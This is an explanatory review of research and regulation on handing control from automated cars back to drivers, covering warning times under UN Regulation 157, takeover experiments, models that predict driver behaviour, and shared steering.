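In many studies of these displays, participants rate how much they trust the car. These ratings are easy to collect, but they do not reliably correspond to what drivers do.

In the robot experiment, neither the accuracy of the information nor the way the robot gave it reliably affected trust ratings, but partly false information delayed takeovers by almost a second. In Ulm, people who had the map but met no oncoming traffic trusted the car less than people without a map, but did not reject manoeuvres at a reliably different rate. A designer who looked only at trust ratings would have missed the delay in the robot experiment and overestimated the map's harm in Ulm.

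Kim found in simulator experiments that telling drivers what the automation was doing, especially announcing manoeuvres by sound, increased their trust and acceptance. This may make the car more pleasant to use, but it doesn't show that drivers would make better decisions in an emergency. The Swedish experiments give a reason for caution, since every driver who hit the object had reported high trust in the car.

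Drivers' ratings of a display can agree with how they behave when using it. People rated the blue sphere the least useful of the four displays, and it produced the most unnecessary braking. They rated the arrow and the carpet highest, and made the best choices with them. But they were rating usefulness, and had just used each display six times. In Wang's experiment, people preferred more information even though it may have slowed them down.

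Taylor and colleagues try to avoid the problem by measuring "behavioral trust", defined as how often drivers comply with takeover requests. Compliance is a better measure of what people will do than a questionnaire, but it is an ambiguous measure of trust. A driver may take over because they believe the robot's message, or because they distrust the car and would rather drive. Compliance is also ambiguous when the car recommends a manoeuvre, because a driver who follows a correct arrow may have checked the lane or obeyed blindly. An experimenter could separate these drivers by occasionally showing a wrong arrow in a simulator and counting how many people follow it.

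## Ten seconds of warning: the rules and the cars built to them

Better displays help drivers use the time they have, but giving them more time is simpler. The best-known legal minimum, ten seconds, comes from *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on roads with a barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists.

Regulation 157 took effect on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. It first limited these systems to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h, but a car approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself when it has to stop. The clauses described here are from the 2023 version. The Council of the EU listed the regulation among those due for further changes in June 2026.

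### What Regulation 157 requires

| Time since the takeover request | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Show a visual signal, add a sound or vibration, shut down films and games on its own screens, and keep driving |
| By 4 s | Escalate the warning, including one the driver can feel |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begin a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |
| Until standstill | Brake at no more than about 4 metres per second squared, with hazard lights on |

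After asking the driver to take over, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts to stop. The hazard may be less than ten seconds away, because the timing of the request depends on what prompted it.

For a planned handover, for instance at a motorway exit, the car must request a takeover early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds. At 60 km/h, driving for ten seconds and then braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared takes 14 seconds and 201 metres. At 130 km/h, it takes 19 seconds and 524 metres. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or a load falling from a lorry, the car must make the request as soon as it detects the problem, however close that is. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power or a burst tyre, it may begin to stop immediately.

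The car must keep driving while it waits and be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any permitted operating speed. In most takeover experiments, a driver who does nothing hits the obstacle, but a car that meets Regulation 157 should stop for a broken-down vehicle whether or not the driver responds. The crash rates in those experiments therefore apply to approved Level 3 cars only when something prevents the car from doing what the regulation requires.

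The regulation has separate rules for an imminent collision, which it defines as one that the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared. If the obstacle is stationary, a collision becomes imminent when the car is 1.7 seconds away at 60 km/h, or 3.6 seconds away at 130 km/h. The car itself must then carry out an emergency manoeuvre, braking as hard as necessary or swerving if it can do so safely. It only has to give the driver a visual signal for this manoeuvre.

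It also limits the driver's ability to override the car. The car may delay switching off self-driving until the danger has passed, and may weaken or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. This clause could protect drivers like the Munich participants who steered round a stranded vehicle into traffic in the middle lane, but it could also do harm if the car has misjudged the lane.

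Another clause deals with drivers who take hold of the wheel before looking at the road. During a takeover request, holding the wheel switches the system off only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that their eyes are on the road or the mirrors. A driver can still take over by steering firmly enough.

### The newer UN rules and China's

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives the adoption date as 24 June and the start date as January 2027.

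Neither of two UN instruments had replaced the ten-second rule by December 2026. The first is a draft UN regulation, provisionally numbered 185. A notice from the United Nations (2026) opened a six-month objection period on 30 July, so the draft cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object. The second is a global technical regulation, which countries have to write into their own law. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, invited comments on the draft in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

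The new rules also differ in approach from Regulation 157. Meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe drafts that rely more on monitoring after sale and a safety case than on fixed tests with pass marks. In a safety case, the manufacturer uses evidence to argue that its system is safe. If regulators apply this approach to takeovers, a manufacturer may have to justify its own warning time. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) gives explanations and examples but adds no obligations.

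China helped write the global regulation and is preparing stricter rules of its own. In Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), the industry ministry says its mandatory standard will set more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4, along with training and information for users. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026), a report on the state-run site China.org.cn, adds that the standard had been drafted and was going through approval in late June, so it had no legal force at that point. Neither report gives a minimum warning time.

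Level 2 driver assistance comes under separate rules. In September 2025, the Chinese ministry published a draft mandatory standard that would make cars check whether drivers are holding the wheel and watching the road. The UN's Level 2 regulation, published in the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, requires drivers to monitor the road at all times. A ten-second rule for drivers who are allowed to look away would therefore not cover a Level 2 car like the one in the Tongling crash.

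### Drive Pilot and Personal Pilot

Two German carmakers sold cars approved under Regulation 157. Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot in 2022, at first for motorway traffic up to 60 km/h and later up to 95 km/h. BMW followed in 2024 with Personal Pilot L3, which worked up to 60 km/h.

Mercedes gives drivers ten seconds to take over, as Liang, Calvert and van Lint note in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025). The prompts become more urgent as time passes. If the driver still does not respond, the car brakes to a standstill with its hazard lights on, calls the emergency services and unlocks the doors so that helpers can get in. BMW's system similarly gives a visual and audible request, then brings the car to a controlled stop if the driver does not respond.

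In 2026 Mercedes left these systems out of the revised S-Class, and BMW left them out of the revised 7 Series. Both said too few customers wanted the systems to justify the cost, which is not evidence that drivers handled takeovers badly.

### Does ten seconds cover most drivers?

On average, drivers take over in less than ten seconds. The Delft review by Liang and colleagues cites a meta-analysis of 520 sets of takeovers with an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. It also cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with an average of 1.14 seconds, but the companies were testing their own cars and the drivers were presumably watching for trouble.

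The review lists eleven studies that recommend a time budget, most of them between 5 and 15 seconds. Eight of the eleven recommend the longest budget they tested or a longer one. For example, a team that tested 4 and 7 seconds chose 7, and another that tested 3, 7, 11 and 15 chose 15. The recommendations therefore show that more time usually helped within the range tested, but they seldom show where it stops helping.

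Average takeover times also obscure how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers most need the warning. Takeover times can't fall below zero but can run ten or twenty seconds longer than usual, so a few very slow drivers skew the distribution to the right. In the meta-analysis, group averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* cites earlier work on takeovers without time pressure in which the averages were 4.5 to 6 seconds but individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7. A warning twice as long as the average would have been far too short for the slowest of those drivers.

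### Three seconds against five

That study also shows what happens after the first response. Its 40 participants, aged 22 to 37, sat in a simulated car travelling at 88 km/h towards a vehicle lying across two lanes. In light or heavy traffic, a voice said "Danger, take over" three or five seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. Participants pressed a button to take control, steered round the obstacle, returned to their lane and switched the automation back on.

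| Traffic and time budget | Time to press the button | Time to pass the obstacle and return to lane | Time until automation back on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, 5 s | 1.10 s | 6.9 s | 2.9 s |
| Light, 3 s | 0.94 s | 7.6 s | 4.4 s |
| Heavy, 5 s | 1.03 s | 8.8 s | 4.5 s |
| Heavy, 3 s | 0.88 s | 9.7 s | 7.2 s |

When drivers had two seconds less warning, they pressed the button about 0.15 seconds sooner, but the whole episode took two to three seconds longer, mostly because they were slower to give control back to the car at the end. The researchers suggest that a sudden emergency had made drivers trust the car less.

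The comparison probably understates the harm done by the shorter budget, because the averages leave out every trial in which the participant crashed. The researchers ended those trials and deleted their data, and the paper does not report how many there were. At 88 km/h, a driver with three seconds must start braking hard within about 1.5 seconds to stop in time, while a driver with five seconds has about 3.5.

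### Asking before the danger is visible

Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time!*, tested longer warnings on the track near Gothenburg where drivers had earlier watched an obstacle and done nothing. The lead vehicle again pulled aside to reveal a stationary balloon car three seconds ahead. This time the car could supposedly drive unsupervised, so people could read or use a phone, and they got a request to take over before the lead vehicle moved. Seventeen drivers got the request 9 seconds before the balloon car and sixteen got it 18 seconds before. Another fifteen steered for themselves with adaptive cruise control on and got no warning.

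Nobody crashed, whereas 28 per cent of drivers did in the earlier experiments, which had no takeover request. The request probably helped by making it clear that drivers had to take over, and all but one of those who received it said afterwards that they had understood the need to act. It cannot be the whole explanation, since the cruise-control drivers had no warning and did not crash either. They were already steering and had no reason to expect the car to do it for them.

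| | Request at 9 s | Request at 18 s |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |
| First look at the road | 3.4 s | 2.9 s |
| Automation switched off | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Start of last unbroken look at the road | 5.7 s | 9.3 s |
| Saw the balloon car before the lead vehicle moved | 6 of 17 | 12 of 16 |
| Began steering, before reaching the balloon car | 2.5 s | 3.2 s |

The first four rows are average times after the request. Drivers in both groups prepared at about the same pace, so the early group had most of its nine extra seconds left to look at the road. The paper contradicts itself on whether this group also used the time to brake early. According to the discussion section, the early group braked as a precaution, but according to the results section, the late group did more of this. The recorded speeds are more consistent with the discussion section, since only the early group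 slowed down noticeably.

These drivers took about three seconds to look at the road, compared with 0.69 seconds in the Daimler experiment. Most of them looked first at the dashboard, where a shrinking red bar counted down the time. They then had to hold two steering-wheel buttons for 0.6 seconds to switch the automation off. This procedure guards against accidental takeovers, but it uses up part of the warning. It would be a poor choice for a car that often gives only five seconds of warning.

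Three of the sixteen drivers with the early request needed ten seconds or more to switch the automation off, although the group's average was five. Two of them failed at the first attempt because they let go too soon or missed the buttons. The third had both feet up on the seat and was using a phone and a notebook. Pipkorn and colleagues think these three would probably have responded too late or crashed if they had been given a 9-second warning.

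Regulation 157 would have covered the slowest drivers differently, by having the car begin to stop after ten seconds. The car would still have been 156 metres from the balloon car at that point, and braking at 4 metres per second squared, it needs only 47 metres to stop from 70 km/h.

### When a warning comes too early

Liang and colleagues warn against requesting a takeover a minute ahead to give slow drivers more time. A driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may take the request for a false alarm, go back to the phone, and respond less readily the next time. They propose that outcomes improve as the time budget grows beyond the takeover time, then gradually decline.

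The rising side of the curve has good support, but the decline is mostly conjecture. The review proposes the curve qualitatively, without a measured peak, and counts comfort and efficiency as outcomes along with safety. A driver who finds a 30-second warning tedious therefore lowers the curve without being in any more danger. Preferences also vary, and in one study the review cites, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. In another study, cited in *Adaptive Time Budgets*, extending the gap between the first and second warnings from seven to nine seconds led people to pay more attention to what they had been doing before.

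The Gothenburg results show a mild form of the same effect. Drivers who got the early request took 3.6 seconds longer to settle their eyes on the road, but they still watched it continuously for nearly nine seconds before reaching the balloon car, compared with about three for the late group. Eighteen seconds of warning was evidently not too long in that experiment, though drivers who receive such requests every day might treat them more casually.

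### Fitting the warning to the driver

An adaptive time budget would vary the warning time instead of giving everybody the same number of seconds. In a 2025 experiment, Liang and colleagues looked for a rule to set it. At Delft, 57 people aged 18 to 72 sat in a simulated car driving itself at 100 km/h. Each person took over nine times, once for each combination of three traffic densities and three versions of a memory task. The request always came seven seconds before the car would reach a crash scene blocking the lane, which the driver had to overtake on the left. Afterwards, participants moved a slider to show how much more or less time they would have liked.

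All the drivers avoided a collision, but in heavier traffic they braked harder, came closer to colliding and felt less safe. They generally wanted more than seven seconds, and those who had taken longer to respond wanted the most time.

The researchers call the time left after the driver's first conscious input the takeover buffer. Their method has two steps. The car first predicts the takeover time, *T*, from the state of the driver and the traffic. It then adds a buffer based on what participants had asked for:

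Time budget = *T* + 6.35 s, if *T* is 3 seconds or less

Time budget = *T* + 5.30 s, if *T* is more than 3 seconds

The car would request a takeover that long before reaching its limit. The paper also fits a straight line to the preferences, 0.86 × *T* + 6.14, which gives similar values without the jump at three seconds.

| Predicted takeover time | Budget from the two-part rule | Budget from the straight line |
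|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 8.35 s | 7.86 s |
| 3.0 s | 9.35 s | 8.72 s |
| 3.1 s | 8.40 s | 8.81 s |
| 5.0 s | 10.30 s | 10.44 s |

Because of the jump, a driver who the car predicts will need 3.1 seconds gets almost a second less warning than one predicted to need 3.0. The straight line would be more sensible to build. Under the two-part rule, a fixed ten-second warning is enough for anyone who takes over within 4.7 seconds.

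The rule came modestly closer than a fixed seven seconds to the time budgets participants said they preferred, with an average error 13 per cent lower. Seven seconds was a weak baseline, though, because most participants had wanted more. A fixed budget of eight or nine seconds might have done as well, but the paper does not report that comparison. The researchers also tested the rule on the same people whose preferences they had used to produce it, and no driver has yet experienced a budget that adapts.

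The paper's other main finding, that performance was best with a buffer of five to six seconds, has another weakness. Every request came seven seconds ahead, so the buffer was always seven seconds minus the driver's takeover time. The drivers with five or six seconds left were those who had responded within two. They may have driven well because they had a large buffer, or because they were already quick and alert. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly varying the warning time.

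Even a well-tested version of the method would be of limited use in an emergency, because a car cannot give nine seconds' notice of something it detects three seconds away. Liang and colleagues intend it mainly for situations that are not time-critical.

### Emergencies no warning rule can reach

To warn a driver ten seconds before a stationary obstacle at 130 km/h, the car has to recognise it from 361 metres. A bend, a crest or a lorry in front can make that impossible with any sensor on the car. Roadside transmitters or other cars could sometimes send a warning, but not about something that has not happened yet, such as a load about to fall.

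Another car cutting in leaves even less time. Regulation 157 requires the car to avoid the collision by itself if the time to collision, at the moment the other vehicle enters the lane, is more than

*v* ÷ 12 + 0.35 seconds

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second, and the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. If the other vehicle is 60 km/h slower, the limit is 1.7 seconds. Below it, even the car's own braking may not prevent a crash. The drivers near Gothenburg took 2.7 seconds just to put a hand on the wheel, and the Tsinghua participants chose poorly with 1.5 seconds even though they only had to press a key.

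A rule about the length of a warning also cannot cover sudden mechanical failures, because the car cannot delay a burst tyre until the driver is ready. The rule does not help either if the car fails to detect the problem and gives no warning.

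## Predicting and correcting the driver's first moves

A warning doesn't help a driver who has already taken the wheel and is about to steer into another car. The car could still help if it could predict the next few seconds from the driver's first movements. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model built to make this prediction. It simulates a boundedly rational driver, who tries to drive well but misjudges distances, shies away from anything that approaches fast, and moves late.

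### Three limits and where they enter

The simulated driver is a computer program. Ten times a second, it receives an observation of the road, chooses an action (a steering command and a pedal command), and earns a reward (a score for how well it is driving). The observation, the reward and the action each model one human limitation.

Misjudged distance enters the observation. The program receives the distance to each surrounding vehicle with a random error added:

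perceived distance = *r* + *ε*

Here *r* is the true distance and *ε* comes from a bell curve centred on zero. The width of that curve, σ, grows with distance up to a ceiling:

σ(*r*) = min(√(σ₀² + (*k* × *r*)²), σₘₐₓ)

σ₀ is the typical error at very close range, σₘₐₓ is the ceiling, and *k* has the value that makes the error reach the ceiling at 150 metres. For a driver with σ₀ of 0.5 metres and σₘₐₓ of 5 metres, the typical error is 1.1 metres for a car 30 metres away and 3.4 metres for a car 100 metres away. The program then combines successive readings and gives more weight to the reliable ones, much as a person who keeps looking gets a steadier idea of where a car is.

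Aversion to looming, the growth of an approaching object in the driver's view, enters the reward. Dividing the angle that the object fills by the angle's rate of growth gives τ, which is roughly the number of seconds until contact. A driver can pick this up without knowing the object's size or distance. While the gap to the vehicle ahead is closing, the program loses points at every step:

*R* = −*c* × tanh(1/τ)

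The function tanh levels off at 1, so the penalty can never exceed *c*, which ranges from 0 to 10. With *c* at 10, the program loses 2.0 points per step when contact is five seconds away and 4.6 when it is two seconds away. By comparison, it earns about 1.1 points per step for driving down the middle of its lane at 100 km/h and loses 8 points, once, for a crash. A strongly averse simulated driver therefore loses more in two tenths of a second near an obstacle than in hitting it. Such a driver will try hard to get away from whatever is in front, and the penalty does not depend on what is coming from behind.

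Delay enters the action. The car carries out the command that the program chose *d* steps earlier:

executed action at time *t* = action chosen at time *t* − *d* × 0.1 s

The delay can range from zero to two seconds. Suppose a driver travelling at 100 km/h decides to brake when an obstacle is 70 metres ahead. Hard braking from that speed takes 48 metres.

| Delay between decision and braking | Distance covered before braking | Result |
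|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 8 m | Stops 13 m short |
| 1.0 s | 28 m | Hits at 35 km/h |
| 2.0 s | 56 m | Hits at 84 km/h |

### Training the program and fitting it to a driver

Sun and colleagues trained the program by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries out commands in a traffic simulator, collects points, and adjusts itself so that commands that led to more points become more likely. In the first phase it trained without human limits for 50 million steps, or about 58 days of simulated driving, on straight motorways with increasingly dense traffic. The second phase was equally long and included the limits. Every half-second the researchers drew new values for the four numbers (σ₀, σₘₐₓ, *c* and *d*) and gave them to the program along with the view of the road. A single program thus learned to drive like many different people, and setting the four numbers makes it imitate one of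 them.

A car can't measure these numbers in a real driver, so it has to infer them from the driving. The model uses a particle filter, a method that keeps many guesses in play at once:

1. It starts with 20 guesses, each a set of values for the four numbers, and shifts each one slightly at random because the driver's state may be changing.
2. For each guess, it simulates the last half-second of driving and compares the result with what the real driver did.
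3. It gives more weight to the guesses that came closer. If a few guesses end up with nearly all the weight, it replaces the poor ones with copies of the good ones.
4. It takes the weighted average as its estimate of the driver, simulates the next three seconds, and flags a collision if one occurs.

The cycle then repeats with the newest half-second. Twenty guesses are few for four unknown numbers. The half-second window may also make it hard to tell a one-second delay from a two-second delay, because in both cases nothing the simulated driver decides within the window takes effect before it ends. Sun and colleagues agree that the choice of window needs further testing.

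### Forty-one drivers and a great many crashes

The researchers call their experiment "vehicle-in-the-loop", but the driving was simulated in the stationary cockpit of a production BYD Han inside a wrap-around projection screen. The 41 participants were aged 20 to 35. In each trial, the car drove itself at 100 km/h towards roadworks in the leftmost of four lanes, with traffic on the right moving at 80 km/h, and the driver had to slow down and move right. The takeover request came 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds before the car would reach the roadworks. Until then, the participant watched the road, watched a video, played a number game on a phone or read a book. Pressing the brake immediately gave the driver full control, including the steering.

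Each person did this 32 times, for a total of 1,312 takeovers. Sun and colleagues tested the model on 200 takeovers that ended in a collision, which they say were 57.3 per cent of all collisions. So about 349 takeovers, more than a quarter, must have ended in a collision.

The adaptive model was compared with two simpler ones. One assumed that every vehicle would keep its speed and heading. The other was the trained program without human limits, which represents a rational driver.

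| Collisions flagged at least this far ahead | Adaptive model | Rational driver | Constant speed and heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 89.5% | 41.5% | 22.0% |
| 1 s | 80.5% | 12.0% | 19.5% |
| 2 s | 58.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% |

A warning two seconds ahead would be very useful, but a designer also needs to know the false-alarm rate, which the researchers could not calculate because they left out the takeovers that ended safely. A device that flagged a collision at the start of every takeover would have scored 100 per cent in the first row, and probably close to that in the others.

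False alarms matter more on the road than in this simulator because collisions are rarer on the road. Suppose the model wrongly flagged one safe takeover in ten. In the simulator, where a quarter of takeovers ended in a crash, about 76 per cent of its flags would be correct. If only one takeover in a hundred ended in a crash, 8 per cent of its flags would be correct. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the real one could be much higher or lower. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier model that classified takeovers as good or bad within a three-second window. Its F1 score, which counts both false alarms and misses, was only 64 per cent.

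The rational driver was also a weak baseline. It was trained to avoid collisions, so it tended to predict that the driver would avoid them too. The result shows that a model of an imperfect driver predicts crashes better than a model of a good one, but it doesn't show that the particle filter helped. Some or all of the gain might have come from giving the program a typical driver's limits and leaving them fixed, and there is no comparison with a program set up that way.

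The researchers ran the model on recordings after the driving sessions, so the car never acted on these predictions. They leave assistance based on the model to future work.

### A crash in the next lane

In one collision that Sun and colleagues describe, the takeover request came eight seconds before the car would reach roadworks. The driver braked about a second later, 190 metres from the roadworks, and stayed in the lane for another 100 metres. The driver then began to move right and, 9.4 seconds after taking over, hit a vehicle coming up from behind in the next lane. The model first predicted the collision 2.6 seconds before it happened, and the version that assumes a rational driver predicted it 1.8 seconds before.

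According to the researchers, the driver was at first preoccupied with the roadworks, which appeared in the model as strong aversion to looming. Later the estimates of close-range error and delay rose, which they interpreted as noisier perception and slower reactions. The distances suggest that the driver may just not have looked in the mirror. The car had covered 145 metres in 9.4 seconds, an average of 56 km/h, and was pulling out into traffic that normally drove at 80. The model has no term for where the driver is looking and would have to represent an unseen car as a badly judged distance or a late reaction, so it can predict a crash correctly but misidentify the cause.

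The researchers checked the inferred numbers against eye-tracking data. They marked the periods when a number was unusually high for that session and counted how many overlapped with unusual eye behaviour. On average, more than 75 per cent of these periods overlapped for the two distance-error numbers, and about 66 per cent did for looming aversion. Roughly half of the periods of unusual eye behaviour did not overlap with unusually high distance-error numbers, and about 40 per cent did not overlap with unusually high looming aversion.

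This agreement is weaker than it looks, because many matches would occur by chance. Gaze counted as unusual if its spread was in the lowest 10 per cent or the highest 25 per cent for the session, so at least a third of all moments qualified, and any overlap counted as a match. Sun and colleagues do not report how many matches randomly placed periods would have produced, and they did not check the delay estimate against the gaze data.

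### Gathering evidence until it is enough

In the Tongji model, delay is a property of the driver. A second family of models treats it as the result of a decision. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, reviewed 28 publications that apply these evidence-accumulation models to traffic, leaving out takeovers from automation. The basic equation is

d*D* = *v* d*t* + σ d*W*

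*D* is the evidence the driver has gathered so far, *v* (the drift) is the average rate at which it builds up, and the last term is random noise. The driver acts when *D* reaches a boundary. A cautious person has a high boundary, and a person who already leans towards one action starts closer to the boundary for that action. The total response time also includes the time needed to perceive the scene and move a hand or foot.

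Looming is the usual evidence in models of braking. Several comparisons in the review favour models in which the driver reacts to accumulated evidence over those with a fixed reaction time or a set looming threshold. In one study of real crashes and near-crashes, the model fitted better if looming still counted, at a reduced weight, while the driver was glancing away from the road. These findings count against the Tongji model's delay, which is the same for every command however urgent the scene, though the filter can revise it from moment to moment.

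Time pressure can be modelled as a boundary that falls over time, so that the driver acts on less evidence. Without noise, a driver who gathers evidence at 0.1 units per second towards a fixed boundary of 1 acts after ten seconds. If the boundary starts at 1 but falls by 0.3 per second, the driver acts after 2.5 seconds, on a quarter of the evidence. When the evidence is stronger, say 0.5 units per second, the falling boundary only brings the action forward from 2 seconds to 1.25. Time pressure therefore changes decisions most when the scene is unclear, and a decision based on little evidence is more likely to be a product of noise.

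If this is right, a hurried driver may be weighing evidence in the same way as before and stopping sooner, rather than switching from deliberation to instinct. But the support for falling boundaries is mixed. In one study of drivers turning left across traffic, only a model with a falling boundary reproduced the response times, but in a later study of the same manoeuvre, a falling boundary did not improve the fit. Bontje and colleagues add that researchers have not tested most of these models on new data. They also disclose that 23 of the 28 publications they reviewed have at least one of them as a co-author.

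A takeover request gives a particular reason to expect a falling boundary, because the driver knows that the car will soon stop driving. Dinparastdjadid (2020), in *Modeling Drivers’ Takeover from Conditional Automation*, applied the idea to 235 takeovers in a large moving simulator at the University of Iowa. The vehicle ahead was either slow or stationary, and drivers had 3, 6 or 9 seconds of warning. Some drivers with the longer warnings took over before the vehicle ahead was growing fast enough in view for a person to detect. At the 55 mph limit, the growth of a stationary car 1.8 metres wide becomes detectable only about 111 metres away, 4.5 seconds before contact. These drivers were responding to the request, since looming can't have prompted them. A boundary that falls from the moment of the request can represent this.

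Dinparastdjadid's model has two streams of evidence, one for braking and one for steering, and whichever reaches the boundary first determines what the driver does. As looming increases, steering gains weight, on the theory that braking alone may no longer be enough. The model matched 96 per cent of the drivers' first choices, but this measures fit, not prediction, because the fitting procedure had used each driver's choice and takeover time to set the numbers for that same takeover. Different sets of numbers also fitted the same takeover equally well. One set might describe a driver who was well aware of the scene from the start, and another a driver who was poorly aware but whose boundary fell quickly. Dinparastdjadid therefore warns against inferring the driver's state from the fitted numbers. The Tongji filter, which infers four numbers from half a second of driving, may well have the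 same problem.

### What a pause might mean

In *Modeling takeover decisions in driving automation*, Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the causes of a late takeover. Each of their 64 drivers, half of them novices, took over eight times in a simulator, by day and by night, at 40 and 100 km/h, with roadside lamps close together or far apart. Everyone drove the same simulated car, but half had read that its brand needed two interventions in 1,000 km of testing, and the rest had read that it needed nine.

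The boundary in this model falls quickly at first and then more slowly:

*a*(*t*) = *a*ₘᵢₙ + (*a*(0) − *a*ₘᵢₙ) × e^(−*kt*)

The average driver needs 22 per cent less evidence after one second than at the start, and 38 per cent less after two, based on the fitted values (2.873 at the start, a minimum of 0.370 and *k* of 0.291). In the fitted model, evidence builds up faster at higher speed and with closer lamps, and experienced drivers need more of it before they act. Drivers who have heard that the car is reliable take about a third of a second longer to perceive the request and move. The model's average error was 0.076 seconds, compared with 0.251 for a version that ignored all these differences.

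The low error does not confirm the explanation. Sheng and colleagues decided beforehand which factor could affect which part of the model. They let experience change only the boundary, so if experienced drivers tended to respond later, the model could represent this only as caution. A version that put every factor into the drift did worse, but they did not try other pairings, such as letting experience affect movement time. They also calculated the errors on the same takeovers they used to fit the model.

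Speed is a bigger problem because the request always came 150 metres before the roadworks, so drivers had 13.5 seconds at 40 km/h and only 5.4 seconds at 100 km/h. The faster responses at high speed may have come from hurry, which should lower the boundary, but in the model they come from faster gathering of evidence. The link with felt risk is also weak. Sheng and colleagues took the weights for speed, lamps and lighting from drivers' risk ratings, but none of the three had a statistically reliable effect on those ratings.

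How a car should help depends on why the driver has paused. A driver who does nothing for a second after the takeover request may not have seen the hazard, may be waiting to be sure, or may be freeing a hand from a tablet. Showing the hazard would help a driver who has not seen it, and slowing the car would help one who needs to free a hand. A driver who is waiting to be sure may need no intervention. A system that treats every pause as sluggishness would interrupt careful drivers along with inattentive ones.

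*Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (2024) fits an accumulation model to drivers' voluntary interventions. Task pressure seems to speed up the process there too. This suggests that a driver under pressure may override the car on weaker evidence that something is wrong, though the override may still be correct.

### Should the car correct the driver?

Sun and colleagues suggest matching the help to the driver's inferred limit. If the driver's reactions are slow, the car might keep control a moment longer, hold back the accelerator or prepare the brakes. If the driver seems to be misjudging distances, it might show only the main hazard on the display and make a lane change harder to start. The simplified display only informs the driver, like the arrows and coloured lanes in earlier experiments, while the other measures change what the driver can do with the steering wheel and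 pedals.

The collision they describe is a good argument for the stronger kind of help. When the two vehicles touched, the driver's car was still 45 metres from the roadworks. At its average speed, it needed only about 15 metres to stop. Staying in its lane and braking would probably have avoided both the roadworks and the vehicle behind. A driver who has not seen that vehicle cannot respond to it without help.

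The car can share the steering with the driver instead of taking over completely. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) proposes that both steer for a while after the takeover request, with authority passing to the driver according to the time elapsed and how well the driver is doing. It models the two as players in a game and looks for an equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing only its own steering.

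Blending works well when driver and car roughly agree. When they disagree, a compromise can be worse than either plan. In a simplified version, the steering angle is

*w* × driver's angle + (1 − *w*) × car's angle

where *w* is the driver's share of authority. In the first Munich experiment on overrides, the car planned to pass a stranded vehicle on the right, and most people who intervened went left. If the driver steers 5 degrees left, the car steers 5 degrees right and *w* is one half, the wheels point straight at the stranded vehicle. A workable system has to choose one side, and then somebody loses.

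If the correction overrides the driver, it adds a second conflict to the first. The driver took over without knowing why the car had handed over control, and now the wheel is pulling the other way. The driver has no time to find out whether the cause is a correction, a fault or a burst tyre. Drivers also do not always yield, and the Munich participants overpowered a wheel that resisted them.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, studied such a struggle between driver and car in a case where the driver was right. At Delft, 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets overtook slower traffic at 50 km/h on a two-lane road. Once in every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent a crash. In one mode, driver and car turned the wheel together, so the driver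 had to work against the car's force. In the other, the car released the wheel as soon as the driver applied more than a light force.

The more strongly driver and car pulled against each other, the less the driver felt that the car had understood their intentions. In written answers, participants said that resistance from the wheel reduced their sense of control, while gentle guidance in the direction they wanted to go improved it. These answers support the objection, but the way participants drove was less worrying. With shared steering, they kept slightly further from a collision with the motorcyclist than when the car gave up control, perhaps because they were involved in the steering throughout. They also reacted sooner, though George and colleagues defined the reaction differently in the two modes. So moderate resistance from a mistaken car did not stop people from overriding it correctly.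 However, these drivers knew that the car might steer them into something, met the same kind of failure in all eight automated drives, and had no pedals to operate. A surprised driver facing a stronger motor might not manage as well.

Correcting the driver can also make the model less accurate. Feng (2026) argues in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that a car that questions or prompts its driver helps produce the behaviour it then observes, so a prediction that was accurate before may no longer be. This is a bigger problem with steering, because once the car has nudged the wheel, the next half-second of driving is partly the result of that nudge. The particle filter would have to subtract the nudge's effect before estimating anything about the driver. The driver may also push back harder, or relax and let the car steer. Feng recommends testing such predictors on new kinds of intervention as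 well as on new drivers, and counting how often they wrongly judge a driver ready. The Tongji recordings contain no interventions, so they cannot show how accurate the model would be after one.

Whether a correction is worth making depends on how often the prediction is right and on what a mistake costs. If *q* is the share of flags that are correct, the car should correct the driver when

*q* × benefit of a correct intervention > (1 − *q*) × harm of a mistaken one

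With the invented false-alarm rate of one in ten, *q* was 76 per cent in the simulator. At that level, correcting the driver does more good than harm on average unless a mistaken correction does more than three times as much harm as a successful one does good. On a road where one takeover in a hundred would end in a crash, *q* is 8 per cent, and correcting is worthwhile only if the benefit of a successful correction is about eleven times the harm of a mistaken one.

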